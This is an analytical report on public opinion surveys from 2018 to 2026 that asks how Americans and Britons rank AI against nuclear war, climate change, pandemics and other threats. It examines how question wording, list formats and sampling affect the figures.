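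The strongest results were mostly a matter of wording. People who wrote "nuclear war" rarely also wrote "war", and people who wrote "climate change" rarely also wrote "pollution" or "the environment". Those who named nuclear weapons were a little more likely to name cosmic events, and those who named pandemics were less likely to name overpopulation. The researchers wondered whether the first group were drawn to dramatic, tangible disasters and whether the second expected disease to keep the population down, but they warned against reading much into either.

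The caution is justified because eighteen threats make 153 pairs, and about eight of those would look unusual at the 95% level by chance alone. Both pairs showed up in both analyses, but the analyses used largely the same people. Rethink Priorities did not single out any pair involving AI. The 9% who named AI would be only about 130 people in the sample, so a moderate link with another threat could easily have gone unnoticed.

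### Naming a threat and choosing it

Rethink Priorities called its order of threats "remarkably consistent" with the one YouGov got from a list in 2023. The top of the ranking is consistent if war and nuclear weapons count as one threat. But AI had a smaller share without the list (9%) than with it (17%), while climate change, pandemics and cosmic events had larger shares without it.

Those other shares were higher mainly because people gave more answers. About nine in ten of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three threats, and the average was perhaps 2.9, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two. The next table adjusts for this by showing how many of every 100 answers went to each threat. YouGov's list included nuclear war but not war in general, so the first row compares YouGov's figure for nuclear war with Rethink Priorities' combined figure.

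| | YouGov 2023, % of people | Of every 100 picks | Rethink Priorities 2024, % of people | Of every 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, including nuclear war | 55 | 28 | 75 | 26 |
| Climate change | 38 | 19 | 58 | 20 |
| A pandemic | 29 | 15 | 37 | 13 |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20 | 10 | 25 | 9 |
| Artificial intelligence | 17 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Four of the five threats have nearly the same weight in both surveys. AI has about a third as much without the list as with it. (The 20% for asteroids comes from Rethink Priorities, which also reports that AI tied with the dying out of the bees just below it. That would put AI joint fifth in YouGov's 2023 survey, though Rethink Priorities does not mention where earthquakes and volcanoes came, and they may have been higher.)

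Some of AI's gap may come from timing, since YouGov's interviews began the day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement and Rethink Priorities' took place fourteen months later. Timing is unlikely to explain all of it. Rethink Priorities offered two other explanations, which it called speculative. People may not think of AI when they think of extinction, but find the idea plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of AI but not mention it because it sounds silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

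The Observatory's experiments favour the first explanation. Otto reports that in the December 2022 study, an average of 40% of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list of three after a single article or video. Only about 8% of the American and Dutch participants combined had named it beforehand, so at least 32% must have added it. In April 2023, the proportion who added AI or moved it up ranged from about 30% for items from Fox News to 52% for one from *The Economist*. Participants evidently had few settled convictions about what might end the world. Self-censorship remains possible, however, because participants could guess the researchers' interest from an article about AI, and the article may have made AI seem a more respectable answer. The Observatory did not test how long the effect lasted.

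By the summer of 2026, about as many of the Observatory's American respondents named AI unprompted as had added it in 2022 straight after a news item. The 34% is perhaps most naturally understood as a measure of how readily AI comes to mind as a possible cause of extinction. On that reading, years of news coverage would have gradually had the same effect as the experiments had in a few minutes.

The Existential Risk Observatory calls this "awareness", which is somewhat misleading. Readers of its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) pointed out that a person can know the argument that AI could kill everyone well and still consider three other threats more likely. They added that whether someone puts AI in their top three is a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. One reader thought that if a quarter of the public put AI in their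 top three, the work of raising awareness was nearly done.

The Observatory agreed with the first two points but doubted that they mattered much, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and very few have three serious candidates other than AI in mind. The British survey gives some reason to disagree, since nine in ten respondents named three threats, and more than a third named each of climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Many may have named threats just to fill in the boxes. But someone who fills the three boxes with climate change, nuclear war and a pandemic leaves none for AI, whether or not they have heard that it could be dangerous.

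When asked for a probability before seeing any news item, the participants of December 2022 put the chance of extinction from AI within a century at 13.5% on average, although more than nine in ten had not named AI as a possible cause. The Observatory says that many people give a number when asked for one, sometimes a high one, even if they do not see the danger at all. It therefore trusts the open question more, though it adds that the trends in the two measures have usually been similar.

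### AI's rank in the American answers

The Observatory has published AI's share for every wave in the United States and the Netherlands, but no shares for the other threats. Its comment on the first study, under *Paper Summary*, says only that people typically named climate change, an asteroid strike or a pandemic. AI's rank is therefore unknown in all five waves, and the rise from 7% to 34% does not by itself show that AI has overtaken any other threat.

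AI's 34% in the summer of 2026 means it ranked eighth or higher among the threats people named. Each person could give up to three answers, so the percentages add up to at most 300%, which leaves at most 266% for everything except AI. No more than seven other threats could therefore have exceeded 34%. A figure of 7% is too low to set a useful limit on AI's rank in this way.

The British shares allow a rougher but more informative guess at AI's rank. With 34%, AI would come fourth in the British ranking of 2024, just behind pandemics at 37%, if war and nuclear weapons count as one threat. If they count separately, AI could come fifth, because at least 33% named war in general. With its December 2025 share of 24%, AI would come fifth or sixth. This assumes that Americans in 2026 named the other threats about as often as the British did two years before, which cannot be quite right. Every new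 mention of AI probably replaced some other answer, and if many of those answers were pandemics, AI could already be third. If the Observatory's sample overstates AI's share, AI could rank lower in the country as a whole.

Researchers could use the Observatory's existing data to find out where AI ranked among its respondents. The organisation offers the data to anyone who asks, and the five waves contain at most about 4,800 answers to sort, not many more than Rethink Priorities sorted for Britain.

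## AI in longer lists of global risks and personal fears

Some researchers ask people about dangers that most of humanity would survive, such as food shortages, cyberattacks and identity theft. Their lists have from fifteen to more than ninety items, and AI has ranked anywhere from third to last. Its rank depends largely on which harm from AI the question mentions.

### Fifteen global risks in 2018

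The most detailed American baseline from before ChatGPT is *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Zhang and Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 about fifteen global risks. Judging by the number of answers, each person rated about five.

According to Appendix B of their report, respondents estimated the likelihood of each risk "happening globally within the next 10 years" on a scale with seven bands, from "very unlikely" (less than 5%) to "very likely" (more than 95%). Each band had a single value, such as 70% for "somewhat likely", which covered 60% to 80%. Respondents also estimated how large the negative impact would be if the risk came about.

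The table gives the average answers for seven of the fifteen risks, from Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C*. A higher impact score means a worse outcome.

| | Likelihood (%) | Rank by likelihood | Impact | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69 | 1st | 2.87 | 3rd |
| Cyber attacks | 68 | 2nd | 2.85 | 4th |
| Failure to address climate change | 56 | joint 7th | 2.25 | 15th |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50 | 12th | 2.69 | 7th |
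| Weapons of mass destruction | 49 | 13th | 3.04 | 1st |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45 | joint 14th | 2.33 | 13th |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45 | joint 14th | 2.29 | 14th |

Americans rated AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, as the least likely risks on the list, in a tie. They rated weapons of mass destruction only four points more likely than AI. If individual estimates had a standard deviation of about 30 points, the margin of error on that gap would be about 3.4 points, so the order of the two is only fairly secure. The difference in expected impact was much larger, with weapons of mass destruction ranked first and AI second to last.

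Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rough measure of expected harm. AI has the lowest score of the fifteen risks, about 1.03 (0.45 × 2.29), just below synthetic biology at 1.05. Climate change scores 1.26, infectious diseases 1.35 and weapons of mass destruction 1.49. The calculation assumes that an impact score of 2 is twice as bad as a score of 1, but AI would rank at or near the bottom under most ways of combining likelihood and impact.

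Climate change came last by impact, even though it ranks high in the surveys about extinction. The wording may explain this. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "failure to address climate change", which sounds like a failure of policy. They listed extreme weather separately, and its impact score was 2.73, close to that of infectious diseases.

The AI item was also broad. "Harmful consequences of AI" could mean unemployment, faulty software or machines that escape human control. The same respondents also judged thirteen specific problems with AI and rated every one more likely than the broad item, although a broad item might be expected to score high because it gives people many reasons to say yes. On average, they put the chance of large numbers of people around the world being affected at 71% for surveillance and 58% for the failure of critical AI systems, one of the two problems they rated least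 likely.

Part of this difference makes sense, because a problem can affect many people without being a global risk. The rest fits YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which naming a specific cause seemed to raise concern about extinction. In 2018, many Americans probably had no clear picture of what "harmful consequences of AI" would look like.

### The Munich Security Index

Since 2021, the Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on international security, has measured how people in several countries see global risks. It builds its index with the consultancy Kekst CNC and, according to its page *Munich Security Index*, repeats a core set of questions every year to track answers over time. GZERO Media (2026) reports that people in eleven countries assessed the severity of 32 risks for the newest edition, between November 2024 and November 2025. The countries were the G7 members (Canada, France,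 Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the four that the conference calls the BICS countries (Brazil, India, China and South Africa).

*New threat hierarchy*, from the trade site Brandsit, describes the AI item as concern about "autonomous robots and algorithms" and reports that it has risen twelve places in five years. On a list of 32, that means it now ranks 20th or higher. AI was not among the G7 countries' top three risks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* lists as cyberattacks, an economic or financial crisis, and disinformation campaigns by enemies.

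Some of AI's twelve-place rise may have come from other risks falling, since environmental risks have slipped down the G7 ranking. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who see climate change, extreme weather and forest fires as imminent risks to their country has declined since 2021 and reached a new low in 2025. The five-year period also begins before the release of ChatGPT, so not all of the rise can be due to what happened after 2022.

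The item may also miss much of the worry about AI. People can express a fear of criminals using AI to break into computers under cyberattacks, and a fear of fake videos at election time under disinformation. Both items rank near the top in the G7. "Autonomous robots and algorithms" seems closer to machines acting on their own, but could equally bring to mind factory robots or the software that decides who gets a loan.

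### The AXA Future Risks Report

The French insurer AXA compares the public's views on risks with those of experts. Ipsos, which runs the survey, says in *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) that it covers 25 risks and that both groups answer online. Atlas Magazine puts the 2025 samples at about 3,600 experts in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18. The experts specialize in insurance, according to AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), so they should know a lot about floods and data breaches but not necessarily about advanced AI.

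According to Claims Journal (2024), respondents to the previous edition ranked emerging risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. The article also mentions people who put climate change "in their top five". Respondents therefore had to choose between risks, as in YouGov's list question, but they could pick more risks from a much longer list.

The experts ranked "AI and Big Data" fourth in both 2024 and 2025, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. Their top ten for 2025 did not include pandemics or, as a separate item, nuclear weapons, although some experts may have had nuclear war in mind when they chose geopolitical instability. In surveys about extinction, by contrast, nuclear war and pandemics usually rank well ahead of AI. The question explains much of the difference, because a privacy scandal or a wave of automation could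 plausibly have a large impact on society within ten years without killing anyone, and the words "big data" encourage people to count both.

In the 2023 edition, the British public ranked AI and big data tenth, while British experts ranked them fifth, according to CIR Magazine's *AI and data rise on list of top risk concerns*. It was the first time the item had been in the top ten for both groups. In 2025, climate change was the British public's top concern for the fourth year in a row, and cybersecurity was second.

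AXA also asks whether public authorities are ready for each risk. In 2025, 33% of the public thought the authorities were ready for risks from AI and 32% for climate change, so people evidently do not think governments have neglected AI more than other dangers. Only 12% of experts thought the authorities were ready for climate change.

### Differences between countries

In the Munich Security Conference's surveys, countries differ most clearly on the environment. Respondents in Brazil, India, China and South Africa have ranked environmental risks first every year since 2021, even though fewer of them now see these risks as imminent. In the G7 countries, cyberattacks have come first for two years running, up from fourth place in 2021 and seventh in 2022. Worry was especially common in Germany, Britain and Japan, where 70% to 75% of people called cyberattacks one of the most serious risks to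 their country.

The order also changes with the news, which can push AI down the ranking. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025) found that Russia and Iran had risen most as perceived risks in the G7 since 2021. A year later, after Donald Trump had returned to the White House, the perceived risk from the United States had risen most in nearly all the G7 countries.

The AXA results suggest that Britain was somewhat more worried about AI than the rest of Europe in 2023, since AI and big data did not reach the top ten among the public in the other European countries. The difference may be small, because a risk in tenth place can have almost the same support as one in eleventh. When YouGov asked people in nine countries about extinction in 2025, the share picking AI varied by only seven points.

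Zhang and Dafoe compared countries on a different question, whether AI and robots need careful management. In the United States 82% agreed, compared with 88% in the European Union, where the EU's Eurobarometer survey had asked the question. But 12% of Americans answered "don't know", compared with 5% of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places. Within the EU, agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. These figures are weak evidence of AI's rank among threats, because a Dutch respondent could want AI managed carefully and still fear floods far more.

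### Personal fears in the Chapman survey

Chapman University in California has run its Survey of American Fears since 2014. The research company SSRS interviewed 1,015 adults for the 2025 wave. Joyful Public Speaking (2025), a blog that follows the survey, describes this as a random sample with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Most surveys about extinction use opt-in panels instead. The Chapman survey uses a rating question, in which people say whether they are very afraid, afraid, slightly afraid or not afraid of each item. The university then ranks the items by the combined share of people who answered "very afraid" or "afraid".

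The table gives the percentage of respondents who were afraid or very afraid of each item, from the full lists in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 8* (2022), *Wave 10* (2024) and *Wave 11* (2025). Until 2025, the survey's AI item was about jobs.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia using nuclear weapons | 59.6 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| North Korea using nuclear weapons | 50.6 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
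| Global warming and climate change | 47.4 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| A new pandemic or major epidemic | 42.4 | 41.2 | 45.2 |
| Computers (2022) or AI (2024, 2025) replacing people in the workforce | 27.6 | 46.8 | 49.2 |
| Technology that I don't understand | 18.7 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Rank of the item on computers or AI | 65th of 92 | 24th of 85 | 17th of 67 |

The 19-point jump between 2022 and 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced "computers" with "AI" in the question. Fear of automation probably grew somewhat after the release of ChatGPT, but the word "AI" may also be more alarming than "computers", since people had worked with computers for decades. Fear of technology in general, an item that kept its wording, rose by only 3.5 points over the same two years.

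Between 2024 and 2025 the AI item rose seven places, although its share grew by only 2.4 percentage points, less than half the margin of error for a difference between two samples of this kind. It overtook six items, including climate change, which it led by 0.4 points in 2025, and gained the seventh place because the researchers dropped a question about the next presidential election. Dozens of fears on the list have shares between 40% and 55%, so a small change in share can move an item many places.

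By 2025 more people were afraid of losing jobs to AI than of a new pandemic, but this does not mean they saw AI as the greater threat to humanity. A worker can fear automation without believing that it will physically hurt anyone, and no item on the list was about AI causing deaths.

### AI in the top ten in 2026

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Americans were more afraid of AI than of a loved one falling ill, including the magazine Futurism in Tangermann's *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* (2026). The reports drew on the twelfth wave of Chapman University's survey series. According to the university's announcement, as reprinted by Targeted News Service, about half of adults were afraid AI "could harm the political process or hurt the economy", which the survey asked about as two separate items.

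The table shows the 2026 top ten beside the 2025 results. The 2026 figures come from Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. According to the article, 1,221 adults took part in the survey online in April 2026.

| Rank in 2026 | | 2026 (%) | 2025 (%) | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Corrupt government officials | 61.1 | 69.1 | 1st |
| 2nd | The US in another world war | 58.0 | 55.3 | joint 5th |
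| 3rd | AI harming the political process | 51.9 | – | – |
| 4th | People I love becoming seriously ill | 51.8 | 58.9 | 2nd |
| joint 5th | People I love dying | 50.6 | 55.3 | joint 5th |
| joint 5th | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6 | 58.2 | 3rd |
| 7th | AI hurting the economy | 49.7 | – | – |
| 8th | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9 | 52.7 | 10th |
| 9th | Biological warfare | 48.2 | 52.3 | 12th |
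| 10th | A terrorist attack | 47.3 | 49.9 | 15th |

Fear of AI harming politics exceeded fear of a loved one's illness by 0.1 percentage points, or about one person in a sample of 1,221, so the two were effectively tied. Fear of AI hurting the economy ranked below fear of both illness and death in the family. Illness is also a broader category than cancer, which the headline named.

Even a large lead would not have meant that Americans were "more scared" of AI. As Joyful Public Speaking pointed out about the 2025 wave, the ranking shows how many people fear each item, not how strongly they fear it. Someone who is terrified of losing a parent and mildly afraid for democracy might answer "very afraid" to one item and "afraid" to the other, and the university would count both answers equally.

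The questionnaire is also a large part of the reason AI entered the top ten. Ayhan, who translated a Phys.org report into Turkish as *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, notes that the researchers first added questions specifically about fears of AI in 2026, so nobody knows how many Americans would have said in 2025 that they feared AI harming politics. The researchers also asked about at least five kinds of harm from AI, which gave it at least five chances to rank high.

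Only the item about jobs can be compared with earlier years, and it suggests a decline. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) puts AI replacing humans at work in the top 25, just behind climate change and Iran using nuclear weapons. Because the item was outside the top ten, its share can have been no higher than 47.3%, compared with 49.2% the year before. A fall of two points could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a rise in the year that AI made headlines for entering the top ten.

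Seven of the eight items in the top ten that are not about AI also had a smaller share than in 2025, and only another world war gained. AI harming politics, at 51.9%, would have ranked 13th in 2025, and AI hurting the economy, at 49.7%, would have ranked 17th, where AI replacing workers ranked that year. The decline across such unrelated fears may partly reflect a change in the sample or the questionnaire, though people may also have been calmer in April 2026 than a year earlier.

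Ranks can mislead because a fear can rise in the ranking even as it declines. Biological warfare and terrorist attacks both entered the top ten although fear of them fell by 4.1 and 2.6 points, because other fears fell more or left the list. The survey's founder, the sociologist Christopher Bader, nevertheless spoke of an increase in these fears and suggested that it reflected a general sense of uncertainty. His colleague Ashley Wendell Kranjac was more careful, warning that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" and that many fears had become less common.

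No item about nuclear weapons reached the top ten in 2026. Russia using them ranked eighth in 2025, with 53.7%, so either this fear dropped by more than six points or the researchers left it out. Climate change was also outside the top ten, as in every wave in the table above, so Americans were more likely to fear what AI might do to politics or the economy than climate change. AI hurting the environment ranked lower, just behind high medical bills in 18th place, and AI harming personal relationships was also in the top 25.

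All five of these items concern damage to society or daily life, and none mentions extinction or loss of control. Some people who fear that AI will escape human control may have expressed that fear through the item on politics or the economy because no item fit it better. But existing fears about politics and the economy can explain the high ranks without them. Americans already fear corrupt officials more than anything else, and economic collapse regularly ranks near the top, so a question that links AI to politics or the economy taps a worry that about half the country already has.

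People who used AI were less afraid of it. Among those who used it at least once a week, 46% feared it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. The pattern was the opposite in YouGov's April 2023 poll about extinction, perhaps because frequent users were then mostly young. Many more people were using AI by 2026.

The Chapman researchers say they cannot tell whether using AI makes people less afraid or whether less fearful people are more willing to use it. Seth Benzell, who studies the economics of AI, thinks fear may fade as more people use AI. Answers about jobs give this idea little support so far. The share of Americans afraid of AI replacing workers stayed at a little under half between 2024 and 2026, even though AI use grew quickly.

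## Worry about AI asked about alone, 2023 to 2026

No pollster is known to have repeated YouGov's April 2023 survey, in which Americans rated AI alongside eight other threats. YouGov kept asking Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, but without the other threats. In September 2026, after prominent people in the AI industry warned that AI might kill everyone, several other pollsters asked about similar fears. As many as 73% of Americans said they were worried, but a question about AI alone cannot show whether they worry more about something else.

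### YouGov's concern question after April 2023

The table gives the percentage of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

| | Respondents | Concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43 |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39 |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36 |
| March 2025 | – | 37 |
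| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43 |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45 |

The late 2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a marketing site's summary of YouGov's results. YouGov's article on the June 2025 survey gives the March 2025 share without a sample size.

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered to one point below its starting level by the spring of 2026. The margin of error on the fall is under four points, even after allowing for weighting, because the first poll was so large. The seven-point rise from December 2024 to June 2025 is also larger than chance would easily produce, since the margin of error on a difference between two surveys of about 1,100 people is roughly five points. Chance could easily produce the smaller changes between polls.

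Much of the early decline in concern reflects a larger share of people with no opinion. YouGov found 43% concerned, 47% not concerned and 11% unsure in November 2023. In March 2024, it found 39% concerned and 44% not concerned, which leaves 17% who took neither side. Among people who did take a side, 48% were concerned in November and 47% in March, close to the 49% in the second poll of April 2023.

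The low point at the end of 2024 looks more like a real drop in worry. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also fell, from 42% in March 2024 to 34% in December. According to YouGov, it then rose to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. The March 2025 survey still found almost the same low level of concern about extinction (37%), which makes it less likely that the December results came from an unrepresentative sample.

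Fear of extinction seems to have risen in 2025 because Americans became warier of AI in general. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned also rose by five points for each of four milder harms: dependence on technology, loss of creativity, deepfakes and less face-to-face contact. Worry about their own jobs was an exception, with about 35% of workers concerned about losing work to AI in both July 2023 and June 2025.

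In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% of Americans overall. Knowing more about AI may make people more worried, but the group was small and young. In March 2024, 10% of Americans said they knew a great deal about AI, including 20% of those under 30 and 7% of everyone older. At the same 10% share, the group in the December survey would be about 110 people, with a margin of error of at least nine points.

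This series also shows a different trend from the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question, in which the share of Americans naming AI doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. The two results are compatible because YouGov mentions AI to everyone, so its question doesn't measure how easily AI comes to mind. Many of the people who started naming AI unprompted may already have been willing in 2023 to say it concerned them if a pollster brought it up.

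### The September 2026 result

In YouGov's next result, published in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. YouGov led with this split. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them adds about five points to the national share. The national figure would be around 50% if concern among moderates had not changed, and in the low fifties, probably the highest in the series, if it had risen half as much as among liberals.

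Some of the split predates the September warnings. In February 2026 YouGov began a survey of 2,177 adult citizens about technology in general. It found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This gap is in the same direction as the one by ideology, although it is between parties and the question did not name AI.

### The warnings and the polls that followed

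Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that a researcher at Anthropic quit in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* for Reuters, reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

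The first poll began within days. Public First interviewed adults online for the news organisation Politico, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Lange reported a poll by Ipsos for Reuters. Other results are in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The table shows what each pollster asked about.

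| Poll | Date in 2026 | Respondents | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worried they have not |
| CBS News | published 18 September | – | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried |
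| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | – | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | published 30 September | – | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | published 8 October | – | The pace of AI development | 64% "too fast" |

Only two of the six polls, Politico's and Quinnipiac's, clearly concern the survival of humanity. A person could think that AI companies have neglected serious harms, such as fraud or unemployment, without fearing that anyone will die. The identical 73% in the Reuters and Quinnipiac polls is a coincidence.

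Politico asked how great the risk was, with options from almost none to "almost certain". Of those asked, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, while 22% thought it very small or absent. The first three groups total 63%, slightly below the "two-thirds" in the news reports. Judging by those reports, the options had no percentages attached, so "moderate" could mean a 5% chance to one person and 50% to another. Someone who agreed exactly with Hubinger might well have chosen "significant".

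The 17% is harder to take literally, because the question was about whether AI *could* destroy humanity, and some of these people may have been almost certain only that it was possible. Taken literally, the figure would mean that one American in six was far more pessimistic than the researcher whose warning had just made the news. Landymore's headline, which describes most Americans as "terrified", also goes beyond the results, since the risk question was not about how people felt.

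When Quinnipiac asked Americans about their feelings, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The combined 73% is 28 points above YouGov's 45% from the spring. Part of the gap arises because only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out people without an opinion would have raised the concerned share in YouGov's March 2024 survey by eight points, and a similar correction to the spring figure would leave a gap of about 20 points.

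Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the wording. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. Anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also worry that it could threaten human survival, but someone could worry about such a threat and still expect humanity to survive it.

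In Britain, YouGov used a different standard again on 10 September, asking whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This measures perceived likelihood rather than worry, and only very roughly, since a person who puts the chance at 2% might call it realistic and one who puts it at 10% might not.

Poll results vary less on policy than on extinction. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, so about 81% of those with an opinion favoured slowing down. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, a total of 77%. When Politico offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue, so about 61% of those who chose favoured a pause. This share may be lower because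 a pause is a stronger demand than a slowdown.

### Whether the warnings raised worry

The warning may not have caused the high figures that followed it. Although 69% of Americans told Ipsos they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight, answers to two questions that had also been asked earlier barely changed. In the Reuters poll, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. Lange notes that this was the highest share since the series began in March, but the margin of error on the change would be nearly four points if the August sample was of similar size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

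Neither question is about extinction, and people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI's everyday effects. YouGov reported that concerns were "rising quickly" by 18–21 September. Fear therefore probably rose, but it is uncertain by how much, and different wording accounts for at least part of the gap between 45% in the spring and 73% in September.

The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, and equal shares of both groups called the risk almost certain. When the *Economist*/YouGov poll asked how serious AI's risks were, Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart. They may agree more on whether AI could destroy humanity than on how much attention its dangers deserve. Trump had been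 dismissing warnings about extinction, which may have made Republicans reluctant to call the risks very serious.

### Why a high share does not give a rank

The new figures for AI are hard to compare with old ones for other threats. Quinnipiac's 73% for AI is higher than the 66% of Americans who were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity in April 2023, but the two pollsters used different wording, three years apart, so the gap doesn't show that AI has overtaken nuclear war. If Quinnipiac had asked in the same week whether nuclear weapons could potentially threaten human survival, the share saying yes might have been 85% or more, since few people would deny it.

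Even a long series with fixed wording has this limitation, because concern about nuclear weapons may have risen faster than concern about AI.

In the YouGov series, concern about AI was 45% in spring 2026, almost exactly its level in April 2023. Concern about nuclear weapons would have had to fall by more than 20 points for AI to have overtaken them by then on the same measure. That is hard to believe, because nuclear war still came first when YouGov (2025) asked Americans for the most likely causes of extinction. AI could more easily have overtaken climate change, which was at 52% in April 2023. A fall of eight points would have put climate change behind AI in spring 2026, and a smaller fall would have been enough by September 2026 if concern about AI had reached 50%.

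### Extinction from AI and from climate change

No new survey rates both threats, so the closest substitute is to compare similar questions from separate surveys. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In December 2025, YouGov surveyed 1,126 adult citizens, and one-quarter thought climate change was very or somewhat likely to do so.

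The two-point difference is well within the margin of error, which would be about four points after allowing for weighting. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that Americans consider extinction from AI about as likely as extinction from climate change. In April 2023, when YouGov asked the same people about both, AI was about nine points behind, at 44% against 53%, so a reader could conclude that AI had since caught up.

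The fall in both figures is a reason to distrust that conclusion. The share who thought extinction from climate change at least somewhat likely apparently halved in under three years, and the share for AI fell by more than a third while other surveys found more people naming AI. Republican opinion on climate change did shift between May and December 2025, when the share who expected serious damage to the global economy fell from 48% to 29%. But Republicans are about a third of the country, so a 19-point drop among them would lower a national figure by about six points, far less than 28.

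The surrounding questions probably explain more. In April 2023, YouGov asked about the same outcome, the end of humanity, for every threat on its list. In December 2025, respondents judged several outcomes of climate change, and more than half expected lost cities, mass displacement and damage to the global economy. Someone deeply worried about the climate could express that worry through those answers and reserve "likely" for what they really expected. If context can change a figure that much, a two-point difference between surveys by different organisations means very little.

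The populations also differ slightly, since The Argument polled registered voters and YouGov's sample also included unregistered citizens. The surveys were six months apart. YouGov's 25% combines "very" and "somewhat" likely, while Jain reports only that voters found extinction from AI "likely", which may not cover the same range.

Equal national shares for AI and climate change could also hide a difference between the parties. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to expect catastrophic outcomes from climate change, while opinions on AI have usually been less divided by party. Republicans may therefore think AI is more likely than climate change to cause extinction, and Democrats may think the opposite. Responses to YouGov's list question showed that pattern in August 2025 but not in September.

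The Argument's poll contains another clue to what respondents meant by "likely". Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly 7% (about 2% of all respondents) named AI as one of their two top issues, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

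Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Alternatively, many people who call extinction likely may not strongly expect it. The headline's "don't care" is too strong because respondents could choose only two issues, but calling extinction likely so rarely affects people's priorities that these answers are a weak basis for ranking threats.

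### Questions from 2026 that do compare threats

On 14 October, about a month after the warnings, YouGov asked Britons to choose the single biggest threat to the UK from a list (*From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest*, 2026). It is unknown whether AI was on the list or, if it was, where it ranked. Even a high rank would be little evidence that people fear extinction from AI, because a hostile government or a weak economy can threaten one country without endangering humanity.

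The other 2026 surveys do not show where AI ranks as an extinction threat either. Chapman University's survey had no item about AI killing people, and the Existential Risk Observatory has not published percentages for other threats.

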